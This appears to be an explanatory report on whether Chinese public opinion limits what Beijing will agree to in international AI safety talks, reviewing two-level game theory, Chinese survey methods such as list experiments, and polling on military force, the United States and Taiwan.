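# Does public opinion limit what China will agree to on AI safety?

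## What does it mean for public opinion to constrain a Chinese AI commitment?

China's government discusses the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) with other states, in multilateral bodies and in a dialogue with the United States agreed in 2026. These talks can lead to an AI safety commitment, which is a promise one state makes to others about how it builds, tests, uses or reports on dangerous AI. China's promises will depend on what its leaders want and what the other side offers. Some observers think they also depend on what the Chinese public will tolerate. In their view, a nationalist public would turn on leaders who gave way to a foreign power, so leaders who know this agree to less than they otherwise would.

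The claim that public opinion constrains China is puzzling, because the country holds no competitive national elections and the Communist Party controls the press. Yet Chinese officials often invoke public feeling. In October 2026 several Chinese companies dropped the footballer Kylian Mbappé over a video in which he allegedly joked about Mao Zedong. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said that anything that "hurts the feelings of the Chinese people" would naturally meet rejection across the country, according to Qazinform's *Football star Mbappé apologizes over Mao Zedong meme* (2026). Chinese diplomats make similar appeals in disputes between states. Andrew Chubb, a political scientist who studies Chinese opinion and maritime disputes, writes that Beijing often presents popular nationalism as a limit on its room for compromise, despite its extensive means of controlling opinion. His chapter in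 *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* (2023) draws on crises from the Senkaku Islands to the Indian border.

Public opinion constrains leaders when they expect a public reaction and therefore refuse or weaken a commitment they would otherwise make. A government that rejects foreign inspectors for military reasons is not constrained by public opinion, even if its citizens also dislike inspectors. But a leader who removes a clause for fear of an uproar is constrained, even if the uproar would never have come. The feared reaction does not have to come from a majority, since a loud minority may be enough.

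### Four levels of commitment

How much the public could object to depends on what China would promise. AI commitments fall roughly into four levels, from least to most intrusive.

| Level | What China would promise | What outsiders would learn | Likely objection at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Shared principles, such as human control over AI | Nothing new | Wording that seems to concede a point to a rival |
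| Incident channel | To warn other governments of serious AI accidents or attacks over an agreed line | What China chooses to report | Admitting failures to a competitor |
| Agreed testing or reporting rules | To test powerful models by a common standard and share results | What the models can do, perhaps how they work | Giving away technical secrets |
| Verified limits | To restrict development or military use and let others check | What happens in data centres or at military sites | Foreign inspectors, and a ceiling on national strength |

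The objections in the last column are inferences from what each level demands, not survey findings. Verification, or checking that another party keeps an agreement, can take the form of declarations, inspections or remote monitoring, which differ in how foreign they would seem to a Chinese citizen. More intrusive commitments are also not always more public. Leaders usually announce a declaration at a summit, whereas an incident channel could run for years without most people hearing of it. A government worried about public opinion might therefore find it harder to make a modest public promise than a larger private one.

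### The home audience in a one-party state

The standard account of how a home audience affects a negotiation comes from Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), which describes a two-level game. At Level I, negotiators for two sides bargain towards a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's constituents accept or reject it, and any amendment reopens Level I. Putnam called the set of agreements a side's constituents would accept its "win-set". A deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap.

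Suppose, with invented numbers, that China and the United States are negotiating how many times a year foreign inspectors may visit Chinese data centres. The US government needs at least four visits to win support at home, and China's leaders can defend up to ten, so the two sides can agree on any number from four to ten. If Chinese opinion hardens and the leaders can defend only six, the range shrinks to four to six, which suits a Chinese government that wanted few visits anyway. If they can defend only three, no deal is possible, even if both governments want one. A small win-set (the set of deals a government can defend at home) is therefore a bargaining advantage, unless it is so small that the talks fail.

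Negotiators therefore have a reason to exaggerate their domestic constraints. In one of Putnam's examples, President Carter warned the Panamanian leader Omar Torrijos during the Panama Canal talks that further American concessions would endanger ratification by the Senate. The Panamanians could partly check this claim by counting senators. A Chinese delegation that cites an angry public has no vote to point to, so its claim is easy to make and hard for the other side to check. But making the claim also draws attention to the risk of what Putnam called involuntary defection, in which a state cannot deliver because its constituents refuse, rather than choosing to break its word. One attraction of bargaining with a one-party government is the expectation that it can carry out what it signs, and each appeal to an unruly public weakens that expectation.

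China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify treaties, but the committee follows the party leadership and is unlikely to stop an agreement the leadership wants. Putnam defined ratification more broadly than a legislative vote, as any domestic process, formal or informal, that an agreement needs for its approval or implementation. He included bureaucratic agencies, interest groups and public opinion among the possible participants. The process did not have to be democratic. In 1930, for example, the prevailing reading of Japan's Meiji Constitution gave the military a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. In China, the decisive consent would come from party leaders and from the ministries, companies and military bodies that would have to carry out an agreement. Citizens could withhold their consent only informally, through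 protest, boycotts, online anger or a loss of confidence in the party.

Publicity matters a great deal in such a system. Putnam observed that the American and Iranian governments both seemed to favour exchanging arms for hostages in the 1980s, and that the talks collapsed once the public learned of them. Disclosure worked like a ratification vote, which a state with strong censorship can postpone or avoid, at least for agreements that leave no visible trace at home.

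### Prevention, alteration and citation

Chinese public opinion could affect the imaginary inspection talks in three ways. It could prevent an agreement if leaders who want one can publicly defend only three visits, too few for a deal. It could change an agreement so that it allows six visits instead of ten, uses a softer verb in the Chinese text, or includes an unpublished annex. Or leaders could shape opinion and then cite it, telling the Americans that six visits is the limit when they could accept ten. The first two are constraints, while the third is a bargaining tactic, although Chinese negotiators may say the same thing in all three cases.

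Telling them apart is difficult because the party makes its decisions in secret. The most careful tests are in Chubb (2021), *Chinese Nationalism and the "Gray Zone"*, which studies nine cases of Chinese coercion at sea short of armed conflict. Chubb starts out sceptical because decades of research on democracies have found that the public has limited influence on foreign policy, especially on matters remote from daily life, and he expects it to have even less where the ruling party faces no elections. Anyone who claims such influence therefore has to give some reason to think that the leaders' own preferences were less hard-line than the public's, and show that calculations of power and interest do not explain the outcome just as well.

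Prevention is the hardest to establish because the evidence concerns an agreement that does not exist. Chubb allows that some actions may be closed to any Chinese leader, such as letting Taiwan declare independence or renouncing the nine-dash line that marks China's claim in the South China Sea. But he argues that even in these cases, one has to show that the leadership, or someone with influence over it, might have wanted to take that action. For an AI agreement, the best evidence would be a draft that senior officials supported and then dropped as public attention rose, with no change in the American offer or in China's security position to explain the reversal. Stated reluctance would not be enough, because leaders can feign it. Putnam recounts that at the 1978 Bonn economic summit, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt pretended to the end to be reluctant about a fiscal stimulus that he privately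 favoured.

If public opinion alters a commitment, that should leave more evidence. Successive drafts might differ, as might the Chinese and English announcements of the same deal, or Beijing might make a concession in private after refusing it in public. But secrecy is hard to interpret. In 2007 Chinese patrol ships rammed Vietnamese vessels that were blocking an oil survey near the Paracel Islands, and state television revealed the clash only six years later. Chubb argues that a government seeking popular approval would have publicised the clash, so popularity cannot have been much of a motive. By contrast, leaders who accept a testing rule and hide it from their citizens may well be trying to avoid a public reaction. They may also just be protecting military or commercial secrets, so concealment alone would not show that public opinion constrained them.

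Public opinion can also influence policy when leaders are already divided. An agency that dislikes an agreement may side with nationalist sentiment to defeat its rivals, and other officials may harden their positions to escape criticism. As evidence of this, Chubb would look for contradictions within the central media, timing close to a party congress or a political crisis, and officials who justify a tough proposal as the will of the people.

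If leaders are using opinion as an instrument, public attention should instead rise after the state has taken its position, official statements and central media coverage should be heavy and consistent, and diplomats should draw foreigners' attention to the public's anger. The timing can be measured, because the search company Baidu has published daily figures on search activity since 2006. Diplomats' appeals to this anger are weaker evidence, since a government that really felt pressure from its public would make them too. These appeals also may not work as intended. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (Chubb 2026) reports that foreigners who already dislike a state are more likely to perceive its displays of resolve, which may entrench their own opposition to compromise.

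None of these tests relies on a match between opinion polls and policy, and a match would prove very little. If most Chinese citizens opposed foreign inspections and the government refused them, public opposition might have prevented an agreement. But the government might also have refused for its own reasons, and citizens might have learned their view from its media. Or both might have reacted to the same event, such as new American export controls. A mismatch is somewhat more informative. Chubb's *Why Was China's Response to U.S. South China Sea Patrols So Mild?* examines a case from October 2015, when the American destroyer USS *Lassen* sailed near the disputed Spratly Islands. Chinese internet users voiced outrage, but the authorities responded with restraint. Visible anger did not dictate policy on that occasion, although it could still have affected how officials presented their response.

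### Pressure from below, management from above

Scholars who believe that public opinion exerts pressure usually start from legitimacy. Li (2022), in *How Public Opinion Shapes China's Foreign Policy*, describes two ways opinion influences policy in democracies. Voters choose leaders who share their views, and leaders in office respond to the public to avoid political costs. China lacks the first, but Li argues that the second can work without elections, because a party that cannot claim a mandate from voters gains legitimacy by seeming to listen. The state does monitor opinion. Since 2008, a research centre at the *People's Daily* has published annual reports on online sentiment, which record cases of governments adapting policy after an online crisis. Foreign affairs began to appear among the top twenty internet events in 2011, and in 2018 the trade war with the United States drew more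 discussion than any domestic event.

Li's best example of a constraint is the meeting of American and Chinese officials in Alaska in March 2021. The senior diplomat Yang Jiechi rebuked the Americans on live television, and within days online shops were selling T-shirts printed with his words. After that, Li argues, any compromise would have looked like bowing to American pressure, and critics at home and abroad could have held the leadership to its rhetoric. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the approval leaders lose at home when they go back on a public stand. The mechanism is plausible, but the case does not show that Beijing gave up a compromise it wanted. Li's example of the combative "wolf warrior" style of recent Chinese diplomats is weaker. He offers the style's popularity as one plausible explanation for its persistence, but under Chubb's tests such a match between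 opinion and conduct is not proof.

The Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China's International Relations Discourse* reviews Chinese academic and press writing up to early 2014 and finds broad agreement that nationalist opinion lets officials take a firmer line but also reduces their flexibility. As an example of the firmer line, the scholar Wang Cungang cites Wen Jiabao, then premier, who referred to sensitive domestic opinion when negotiating with the United States over the exchange rate. On flexibility, a 2014 editorial in the *Global Times*, a party-owned newspaper, claimed that the public would accept compromise in almost no area of foreign policy. Some academics described a vicious cycle in which an unsatisfactory decision provokes discontent, which then limits the options for the next decision.

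Most of these writers wanted officials to manage public opinion better rather than obey it more. The official term is *yulun yindao*, or channelling public opinion, which combines press conferences and online dialogue with instructions to the media. Chen Jian, a former senior United Nations official, accepted that ordinary people would react emotionally to events but urged officials not to let that change the direction of policy. Jia Qingguo, an international relations scholar, thought that a more open foreign policy would make the public more reasonable. Wang Cungang described the relationship between opinion and the authorities as interactive but not institutionalised, and the Asan Forum review judges the public's overall influence on policy change to be very weak. An obvious gap in this literature is that these writers did not discuss the censorship they were working under.

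Brookings' *Chinese Public Opinion*, from around the end of 2011, makes the management argument from the outside. It describes how the party's Propaganda Department, the Foreign Ministry and the Xinhua news agency determine what citizens read about foreign affairs, and examines why a government able to calm nationalist anger so often leaves it alone. In early 2010, Beijing reacted furiously to American arms sales to Taiwan and President Obama's meeting with the Dalai Lama, though it had known of both months ahead and could have prepared the public. In April 2005, when anti-Japanese demonstrations threatened to get out of control, the Ministry of Public Security banned further protests and censors blocked messages calling for them. The movement ended within a week, without a major backlash.

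Those episodes show that the state can clear protesters from the streets, but not how much approval the party loses by doing so, or whether leaders avoid some agreements rather than risk that loss. Managing public opinion can also create pressure on leaders later. China's schools and media have spent decades teaching citizens to care about remote reefs and islands, so a leader who now wanted to trade one away would face public opposition.

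The maritime record supports the sceptics. Chubb found that popular nationalism plausibly played a part in three of his nine cases, and even in those it is not clear that China would have acted differently without it. But in all nine cases China was asserting itself, which leaders and nationalists both largely wanted. An AI safety commitment would require leaders to accept a limit, possibly one that foreigners could inspect. The public might have some power to stop them from agreeing to that, even if it has little power to push them into assertive action.

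## How is opinion measured in China, and how far can the answers be trusted?

A survey could test whether the Chinese public would reject foreign inspectors in data centres, as some observers say. But a survey in China goes through several stages, from official permission to publication, and each can add errors. Readers can allow for an error that pushes answers in a known direction, but it is much harder to allow for questions the survey left out or people it did not reach.

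### Permission and recruitment

The party has tolerated surveys of political attitudes since the 1980s. In *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, a review for policymakers, Truex (2025) writes that the 2000s were probably the golden age of this research. During that decade, Chinese and foreign universities jointly ran national face-to-face surveys, using satellite positioning to find people who are hard to sample. The surveys were expensive, and researchers needed the government's support for their questionnaires.

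Such partnerships have become harder to arrange over the past ten years. Gueorguiev points out in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* that restrictions on polling also make it difficult for anyone outside the state to survey citizens. These limits can distort the record even if every respondent is honest, because researchers are likely to drop questions that officials might refuse. For example, a foreign university might well avoid asking whether citizens would trust their government to report a serious AI accident.

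Many researchers now use online panels, pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys for money or other rewards. Some panel members are in effect professional survey takers who rush through the questions. Bots also fill in questionnaires, so researchers build filters to remove poor responses. Truex recalls a senior China scholar saying that the data had become too unreliable to make such projects worthwhile.

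### Who is missing from online panels

Online panels contain too many young, urban and educated people, and often too many party members. Gueorguiev's two 2021 surveys on relations with the United States show how large the imbalance can be. The table compares the second with China's internet users.

| Group | Share of Gueorguiev's sample, autumn 2021 | Share of Chinese internet users, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
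| Aged 41–50 | 6.2% | 18.7% |
| Aged 51–60 | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Over 60 | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| Junior high school or less | 6.2% | 59.7% |
| Higher education | 70.7% | 18.8% |

The right-hand column leaves out people who don't use the internet, so the gap with the whole adult population is probably wider. Gueorguiev argues that internet surveys have tended to produce similar findings to scientific samples, even when the people surveyed differ. That may be true for some questions, but it isn't safe to assume for a new subject such as AI inspections.

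Researchers can try to correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches known facts about the population. Gueorguiev's second survey included only 17 people over 60. Each would have to count about 16 times to match their share of internet users, so a few unusual answers could determine what the whole age group appeared to think.

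Quotas avoid such extreme weights because the survey stops accepting people of a given age, sex or region once enough have answered. But quotas control only the traits they cover, so a panel company can fill its quota of 65-year-olds entirely with people who enjoy using a smartphone. Neither weighting nor quotas help with groups that hardly appear in the sample. Truex has never seen a survey with an adequate sample of Tibetans or Uyghurs.

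### Wording, translation and the "standard answer"

Different questions can make the same public look cooperative or unilateralist. In 2025 two American organisations, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center, asked whether China should be more willing to decide global problems within the United Nations, even if it sometimes had to accept a policy that was not its first choice. Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* that 77% agreed. They also cite an April 2024 Tsinghua University survey that asked how China should address disagreements with other countries. In that survey, 33% chose multilateral institutions and international law, while 42% preferred to rely on China's own strength.

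These results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. The American organisations asked whether respondents agreed or disagreed with compromise, whereas Tsinghua listed the United Nations as one of several options. An advocate of AI treaties could therefore accurately quote the 77%, and a sceptic the 33%.

Translation adds another difficulty. Chinese speakers recognise "a collective walk" as a euphemism for a protest, a meaning that a literal English translation would hide. For an AI agreement, a translator would have to choose between *hecha*, the usual arms control term for verification, and *jiancha*, an everyday word for a check or inspection. *Jiancha* could easily sound more like an accusation.

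Respondents also bring habits from school. Truex quotes the scholar Yasheng Huang, who found in his own surveys that some people treated the questionnaire as an exam and tried to guess the standard answer. People can do this even when they aren't afraid. Someone who has never thought about limits on computing power can still work out what the government would probably want to hear.

Other people decline to answer. Truex and Xiaoxiao Shen estimate that roughly 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime in surveys. Women, older people, rural residents and people with less education are more likely to give no answer. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier research and finds that better-off people refuse less often but give false answers more often, while poorer and less educated people tend to refuse. Some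 of those who refuse may not understand the question, rather than being afraid to answer it.

### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets people disclose a risky view without stating it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher wants to know how many people would accept foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres, and randomly assigns 2,000 participants to two equal groups. The first group sees four harmless statements about topics such as food or sport, and the second sees the same four plus one in favour of inspectors. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. The average is 2.1 in the first group and 2.6 in the second. Because the groups were assigned at random, the extra 0.5 must come from the added statement, which means about 50% of people agree with it.

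Researchers can't tell from an answer of "three" which three statements the person agreed with. This protection fails for people who agree with every statement or with none, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would accept or reject as a set.

The price of this privacy is precision. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, give the variance of the estimate, a measure of how much it would vary from one sample to another, as

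[π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1)

where π is the true share of people who hold the view, N is the number of people, V is the variance of the count of harmless items, and C is the covariance between that count and the sensitive view. They set π at 0.5 and N at 2,000, and took V as 0.75 and C as 0.025, the averages in past studies. The bracket then comes to 0.25 + 3 + 0.1, or 3.35. Almost nine-tenths of the uncertainty therefore comes from the harmless items. The standard error is 4.09 percentage points, so the margin of error is about eight points either way, and the invented 50% could be anything from 42% to 58%. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have a margin of about two points. A list experiment would need 28,000 people to match it.

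An unbiased but imprecise method can therefore be less accurate than a slightly biased but more precise one. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment on 2,000 people becomes the better choice only if concealment shifts the direct answers by more than 3.9 points, or 5.6 points with 1,000 people. Comparing groups requires even larger effects. A survey of 2,000 could reliably show that young and old people differ in their real views only if the difference were more than 20 points.

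### How much do Chinese respondents conceal?

Direct questions in authoritarian countries overstate support for the regime by 14.2 points on average, according to the corrected results from 21 studies that Blair and colleagues pooled. The studies vary so much that a new one would have only an even chance of finding an overstatement between 4.5 and 23.9 points.

Carter, Carter and Schick produced one of the largest estimates of how far Chinese respondents hide their views. They ran two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, in June and November 2020, with quotas for age, gender, income and province. According to Truex's summary, about 95% of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, but a list experiment put his support at 65–70%. Fear of protesting showed a similar pattern. When asked directly, 8% of those who said they would not protest gave fear as the reason,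 whereas the list experiment suggested that fear kept nearly 40% of all respondents from protesting.

A gap of 25 to 30 points is too large to be explained by sampling error, although some of the people behind it may be neutral rather than secretly opposed. Careless answering is a stronger objection. Counting statements is tedious, and respondents who pick a number without reading the list will lower an estimate of 95%, which looks the same as concealment. The researchers checked for this by asking about harmless matters such as hiking and travel both directly and in a list. About half of the respondents seemed to be answering carelessly, but the main results hardly changed when they were excluded. The estimates may also be too high, because people who fear online surveillance may hide their views even in a list. The researchers therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on support for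 the party.

Other list experiments have found that direct questions exaggerate trust in the central government by anywhere from 4 points, in face-to-face interviews in 2012–13, to 28 points online. The exaggeration also varies by topic. In an online survey of 1,602 people in 2018, direct questions overstated trust in local government by about 5 points, trust in the central government by 14, and support for abolishing the presidential term limit by 23. Truex concludes that surveys almost certainly inflate support for the party, but that the party still has broad support.

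Concealment can also mislead researchers about who holds a view and why. Li and colleagues compared two national face-to-face surveys, one with a direct question about trust in local officials and one with a list experiment. The expansion of social welfare was associated with greater trust in the direct answers, but that link vanished or reversed in the list experiment. The same doubt would apply to a poll that found graduates more willing than others to accept AI inspectors, because the two groups might differ in how willing they are to admit it.

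### Is the hawkish answer the safe one?

These list experiments asked about leaders, officials and the political system, so their results don't justify subtracting 14 or 30 points from a foreign policy poll. Blair and colleagues offer a better way to think about a new subject. In their theory, people distort a sensitive answer only if they have someone in mind who might judge it, believe this person could learn what they said, think they know which answer the person prefers, and expect to suffer in some way for giving a different one. The person could be a police officer, an interviewer or a relative in the next room.

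All four conditions can hold for a question about Xi Jinping. On foreign policy, answering openly is probably riskier for one side than the other. Gueorguiev argues that Chinese internet users can post hawkish comments more safely than dovish ones. Censors may object to an aggressive nationalist's tone, but they are likely to object to the whole message of someone who proposes engagement with a rival. A similar caution may carry over into surveys. Truex notes that Liu and Li, who conducted a poll on Taiwan, suspected that peer pressure had inflated support for military action. If so, ordinary polls overstate how hawkish people are, although nobody has established by how much.

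AI may not fit this pattern. China's government presents itself as a champion of international AI governance, and in July 2026 it called for countries to build a fair system together, according to CGTN (2026), the international arm of the state broadcaster. The safe answer to a general question about global AI rules is therefore to support them. The safe answer on foreign inspectors is less obvious, because respondents could follow either the government's enthusiasm for global rules or its defence of sovereignty. Polls could therefore overstate both support for AI cooperation in general and opposition to its most intrusive forms.

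### A worked case from Tsinghua University

*Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) is the third in an annual series from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It is one of the few regular sources on what Chinese people think about security, and it includes questions about AI. The centre surveyed mainland adults online on 1–11 July and 5–11 September 2025, with controls for gender, age, region and urban or rural status. It received 2,162 responses and kept 2,000, but does not explain how it recruited people or why it rejected the other 162. The text also combines results from the two periods, so readers cannot see whether opinion changed between July and September.

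In 2025 the centre added "neutral" and "don't know" options to some questions. People without an opinion no longer had to invent one, but the change makes comparisons with earlier years harder. For example, 49.05% of respondents considered the world safe, 18.25% unsafe and 32.7% were neutral. Excluding the neutral answers, 73% considered it safe and 27% unsafe. The report describes a proportional adjustment of this kind to make the 2024 and 2025 data comparable, but its explanation is confusing because it refers both to adjusting the older data and to removing the middle options. It then says that negative views fell by "nearly 30%" in a year, but doesn't show the adjusted figures. Some of that fall may come from the new neutral option.

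Removing neutral answers also assumes that the people who gave them would have split the same way as everyone else. The 2018 survey on presidential term limits gives reason to doubt this. Among people who took a side when asked directly, 60% supported abolishing the limit. Among those who answered "neutral", the list experiment estimated support at 44%.

Before asking about the United States, the Center for International Security and Strategy showed some respondents news reports on trade. The control group, which read nothing, gave the country an average rating of 40.67 on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 48.05 among those who read positive news, 49.82 after neutral news and 35.27 after negative news. A short text moved the average by several points, which suggests that many people's attitudes are not fixed. Figures for "all respondents" in this part of the survey report combine all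 four groups, so the control group is the best guide to ordinary opinion.

The most serious defect is in the figures on trade countermeasures against the United States. The report states that 85.10% of all respondents support them, "with 94.78% expressing 'complete support'". The second figure cannot be a share of all respondents, so it may be a share of supporters only, which would put complete support at about 81% of all respondents. But the next sentence gives complete support as 55.64% in the control group and 48.76% among those who read positive news. If the four groups were about the same size, the other two would have to average 109% for the overall figure to reach 81%. The 85.10% may still be right, but the report gives no usable measure of how strongly people felt.

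The table of security threats has a smaller error, as the answers in each row add up to about 102.6%. The report says that rounding may affect totals, but rounding cannot explain an excess that large, or one that is almost the same in every row. The percentages were most likely calculated by dividing by the wrong number of people. If so, the effect is small, and a figure of 40%, for example, should be 39%.

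These look like mistakes in analysis and editing rather than signs of invented data. Large differences between answers are probably still reliable, but small changes from year to year are less so. The centre also has an interest in how the results look abroad. It promises an "unfiltered" view of Chinese opinion, but one of its main stated objectives is to explain China's policy positions to the world.

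### A telephone survey and a state media poll

The Chicago Council and Carter Center survey called random mobile phone numbers instead of using an online panel, so adults who had never joined a panel could take part. The research organisation NORC designed the survey, and a local company's interviewers completed 1,002 calls between 25 April and 16 June 2025. They called each number up to eight times and could speak major dialects as well as Mandarin. Answers varied with education. Among all respondents, 41% wanted China to play a dominant role in the world, compared with 35% of graduates, so a panel made up mostly of graduates would have underestimated support for this.

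Smeltz and colleagues give a margin of error of 4.12 points. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of 3.1 points, but the sample design and weights increased the variance by a factor of 1.77, so the survey is about as precise as 566 independent interviews. Small leads are therefore uncertain. For example, 48% preferred shared leadership, seven points more than preferred dominance, but the margin of error on that difference is nearly eight points.

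Even when a survey dials numbers at random, the people who agree to talk are not a random sample. The researchers drew 91,806 numbers and completed about one interview for every 92 of them, although they may not have called every number. Those who took part may be unusually confident or patriotic. They were also speaking to a stranger over a state-owned network, which offers less privacy than an anonymous online form. To reduce the risk, the researchers asked only about foreign policy rather than domestic politics. Smeltz and colleagues still warn of self-censorship and recommend some scepticism, while noting that other organisations have found similar patterns. Those similar findings are more reassuring about the sampling than about respondents' honesty, since the same caution could affect every survey.

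State media polls are much weaker evidence. In July 2026, after an AI conference in Shanghai, CGTN published a poll of internet users around the world in which more than 80% agreed with each of several statements about AI governance. CGTN gave no sample size, sampling method or breakdown by country. Polls of this kind generally count whoever chooses to respond, and adding more volunteers does not make them more representative. One statement was that more developing countries should help write the rules, which is also China's position. Because the respondents were from around the world, the results would not measure Chinese opinion even if the sampling had been sound.

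## What do Chinese citizens think about military strength and the use of force?

Chinese citizens expect their armed forces to keep getting stronger. In its 2025 online survey, the Center for International Security and Strategy asked how China's strength in different fields would change over the next decade. Respondents' expectations were highest for military power and technological innovation. People aged 18–44 gave both an average score of 4.29, compared with 4.03 for economic strength. These are forecasts, so they don't measure whether respondents want a stronger military.

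The 2025 telephone survey by the Chicago Council and the Carter Center comes closer to measuring what people value. Smeltz and colleagues report that 79% called military strength a very important reason for China's influence in the world. Technology (76%) and economic power (73%) were close enough behind that the order could be due to chance. The survey also found that 69% said China's unique character made it the greatest country in the world.

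In the Tsinghua survey, 76.15% agreed that China could set up military bases overseas when necessary, even if this meant greater losses of people and property, and 35.6% agreed completely. Because the question mentions losses, this result is more striking than support for bases alone would be. But respondents weren't told how large the losses might be, and the phrase "when necessary" allowed them to imagine a case in which they would already want a base.

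In a national online survey published in 2020, Chinese citizens supported military spending in the abstract, but less so when they weighed it against other domestic priorities. Those with more national pride tended to support the military more and also to have stronger anti-war feelings. They may therefore want a powerful military mainly to keep China out of war.

### Suspicion of the United States

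Most Chinese respondents distrust American intentions. In a 2025 survey by the Center for International Security and Strategy, 78.84% agreed that the United States was "attempting to contain China's development and rise", while 12.95% thought it wanted healthy competition and 14.88% thought it wanted to cooperate for common prosperity. Respondents could agree with more than one statement, and some had just read news about trade. In every group, the most common reason for supporting trade countermeasures was to safeguard national dignity (79–85%), ahead of protecting industries or gaining leverage in negotiations. If people think about an AI agreement in the same way, whether it seems to respect China's dignity could matter as much as its technical terms.

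People can distrust the United States without wanting a confrontation. *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance* (Camenzind Broomby, 2025) reports that only 17% of respondents in the telephone survey saw the United States as a friend of China, but 61% wanted a balanced approach that combined friendly cooperation with limits on American power where appropriate. Sharing world leadership was only slightly more popular than dominance. Women were more likely than men to prefer dominance (45% to 38%), and adults under 30 were the strongest supporters of sharing.

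*Sovereignty, Security, & U.S.-China Relations* (Zeller, Sexton and colleagues, 2025) found the same mixture in a September 2024 online survey of 2,211 Chinese internet users aged 18–54. 23.5% had a favourable attitude to the United States and its people, 33.1% had an unfavourable one, and the rest were neutral. But 69.6% agreed that a friendly and peaceful relationship with the United States was necessary for China's continued prosperity, while 6.2% disagreed.

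### How much support is there for a war over Taiwan?

When researchers have asked Chinese citizens about war, they have most often asked about Taiwan, and their results vary enormously. Support for armed unification was 6% in a 2013 survey and 85.1% in a 2016 online survey. Taiwan Insight's *Support for Armed Unification with Taiwan among Chinese Urbanites* (2021) suggests that the 2013 figure may include only people who want to use force at the earliest opportunity. Many others support the official policy, which is to seek peaceful unification but allow force under conditions set out in China's Anti-Secession Law. The 2016 figure may come from a biased sample.

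Later researchers have asked more precise questions. *Assessing Public Support for (Non-)Peaceful Unification with Taiwan* (Liu and Li, 2023) asked people about five policies, from an all-out attack to separate governments with no requirement to unify. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* (Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang, 2024) reused the same options. The Carter Center and Emory University have also started a regular survey, and *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports its first results. The table compares the main findings.

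| Source | Date and sample | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Li | 2020–21; 1,824 people | Launching a war to take back Taiwan entirely | 55% in favour |
| Aksoy and colleagues | June 2023; 3,193 people | An outright invasion | 58% in favour |
| Zeller and colleagues | September 2024; 2,211 people | "Force should not be used under any circumstances" (paraphrased) | 55.1% agreed, 24.5% disagreed |
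| Zeller and colleagues | July–August 2025; 1,428 people | Taiwan should not be unified by force under any circumstances | 51% agreed, 29% disagreed |
| Zeller and colleagues | October 2025–January 2026; 2,506 people | The same statement | 38% agreed, 45% disagreed |
| Zeller and colleagues | October 2025–January 2026; 2,506 people | A full-scale attack if Taiwan declares independence | 32% in favour |

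Nearly all of the 55% who supported a war in Liu and Li's survey were also open to something milder. Respondents judged each policy separately, so they could accept several, according to INDSR, a Taiwanese defence think tank. Attacks on outlying islands had 58% support, economic sanctions 57% and the status quo 55%. Hayley Wong of the *South China Morning Post* reports that a third of respondents opposed a full-scale war, and almost a quarter would accept separate political systems without eventual unification. Only one person in a hundred rejected every option except war.

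The 2024 survey shows that these answers can be unstable. Although 55.1% said that force should never be used, the next question asked how long China should wait before using it, and only 18.1% said that no military action was needed. Another 33.5% said within five years, and 20.3% said within one. Since 81.9% named some period, at least 37% of the sample must have ruled out force in one answer and set a time for it in the other. The second question may have led people to assume that force would eventually be used. Still, many respondents do not seem to hold a settled view that a leader would have to obey.

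Opposition to force fell sharply in late 2025. The statement was the same in summer and winter, but the winter introduction also mentioned that people could neither agree nor disagree. This is unlikely to explain the change, because the share who took neither side fell from about 20% to 17%. The summer survey was a pilot, however, so differences between the samples may explain part of the shift. (The report on the survey gives the winter share who disagreed as 47% in one place and 45% in others.)

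Even in the winter survey, people distinguished between kinds of force. If Taiwan declared independence, 81% would support limited operations against offshore islands such as Kinmen and Matsu, and 62% would support economic sanctions. Half agreed that military force would only make the Taiwan issue worse, twice as many as disagreed. Zeller and colleagues conclude that the public may be more dovish than Liu and Li found. The fall from 55% to 32% is large, but the later question described a specific crisis and listed smaller operations alongside a full-scale attack, which may have made a full-scale attack less attractive.

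Technology matters less to Chinese views on Taiwan than American debates suggest. In the winter survey, 80% said that unification mattered because it would resolve a long-standing historical issue, while 45% considered Taiwan's semiconductor industry important. Data centres and AI models have no comparable historical significance to the nation, so willingness to fight for Taiwan is a poor guide to how people would react to limits on them.

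### Support for force in other disputes

Chinese citizens also give hawkish answers about other neighbours, especially where territory is involved. Given only two options in the 2024 survey, 79.7% preferred to maintain China's border and sovereignty in the Himalayas "even if conflict" followed, and 20.3% chose to negotiate and compromise. On the South China Sea, where the Philippines and Vietnam dispute China's claims, 81.1% agreed that both countries should drop their protests and accept Chinese sovereignty, "regardless of what international law says". This suggests that many citizens would put a territorial claim above an international rule, though they might still accept a rule that didn't affect China's territory.

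Longer lists of options produced less support for force. Respondents read that some Japanese politicians wanted to change the country's pacifist constitution to allow offensive military action. Military intervention was the most popular of five responses, at 36%, but 60.5% chose a diplomatic protest, a summit or an offer to withdraw China's claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan calls the Senkakus. Almost one in ten chose the offer to withdraw the claim, though many observers regard it as untouchable. Zeller and colleagues' survey report describes the 36% as support for intervention if Japan changed its constitution, but the question mentioned only a proposal, so these respondents were more willing to use force than that description suggests.

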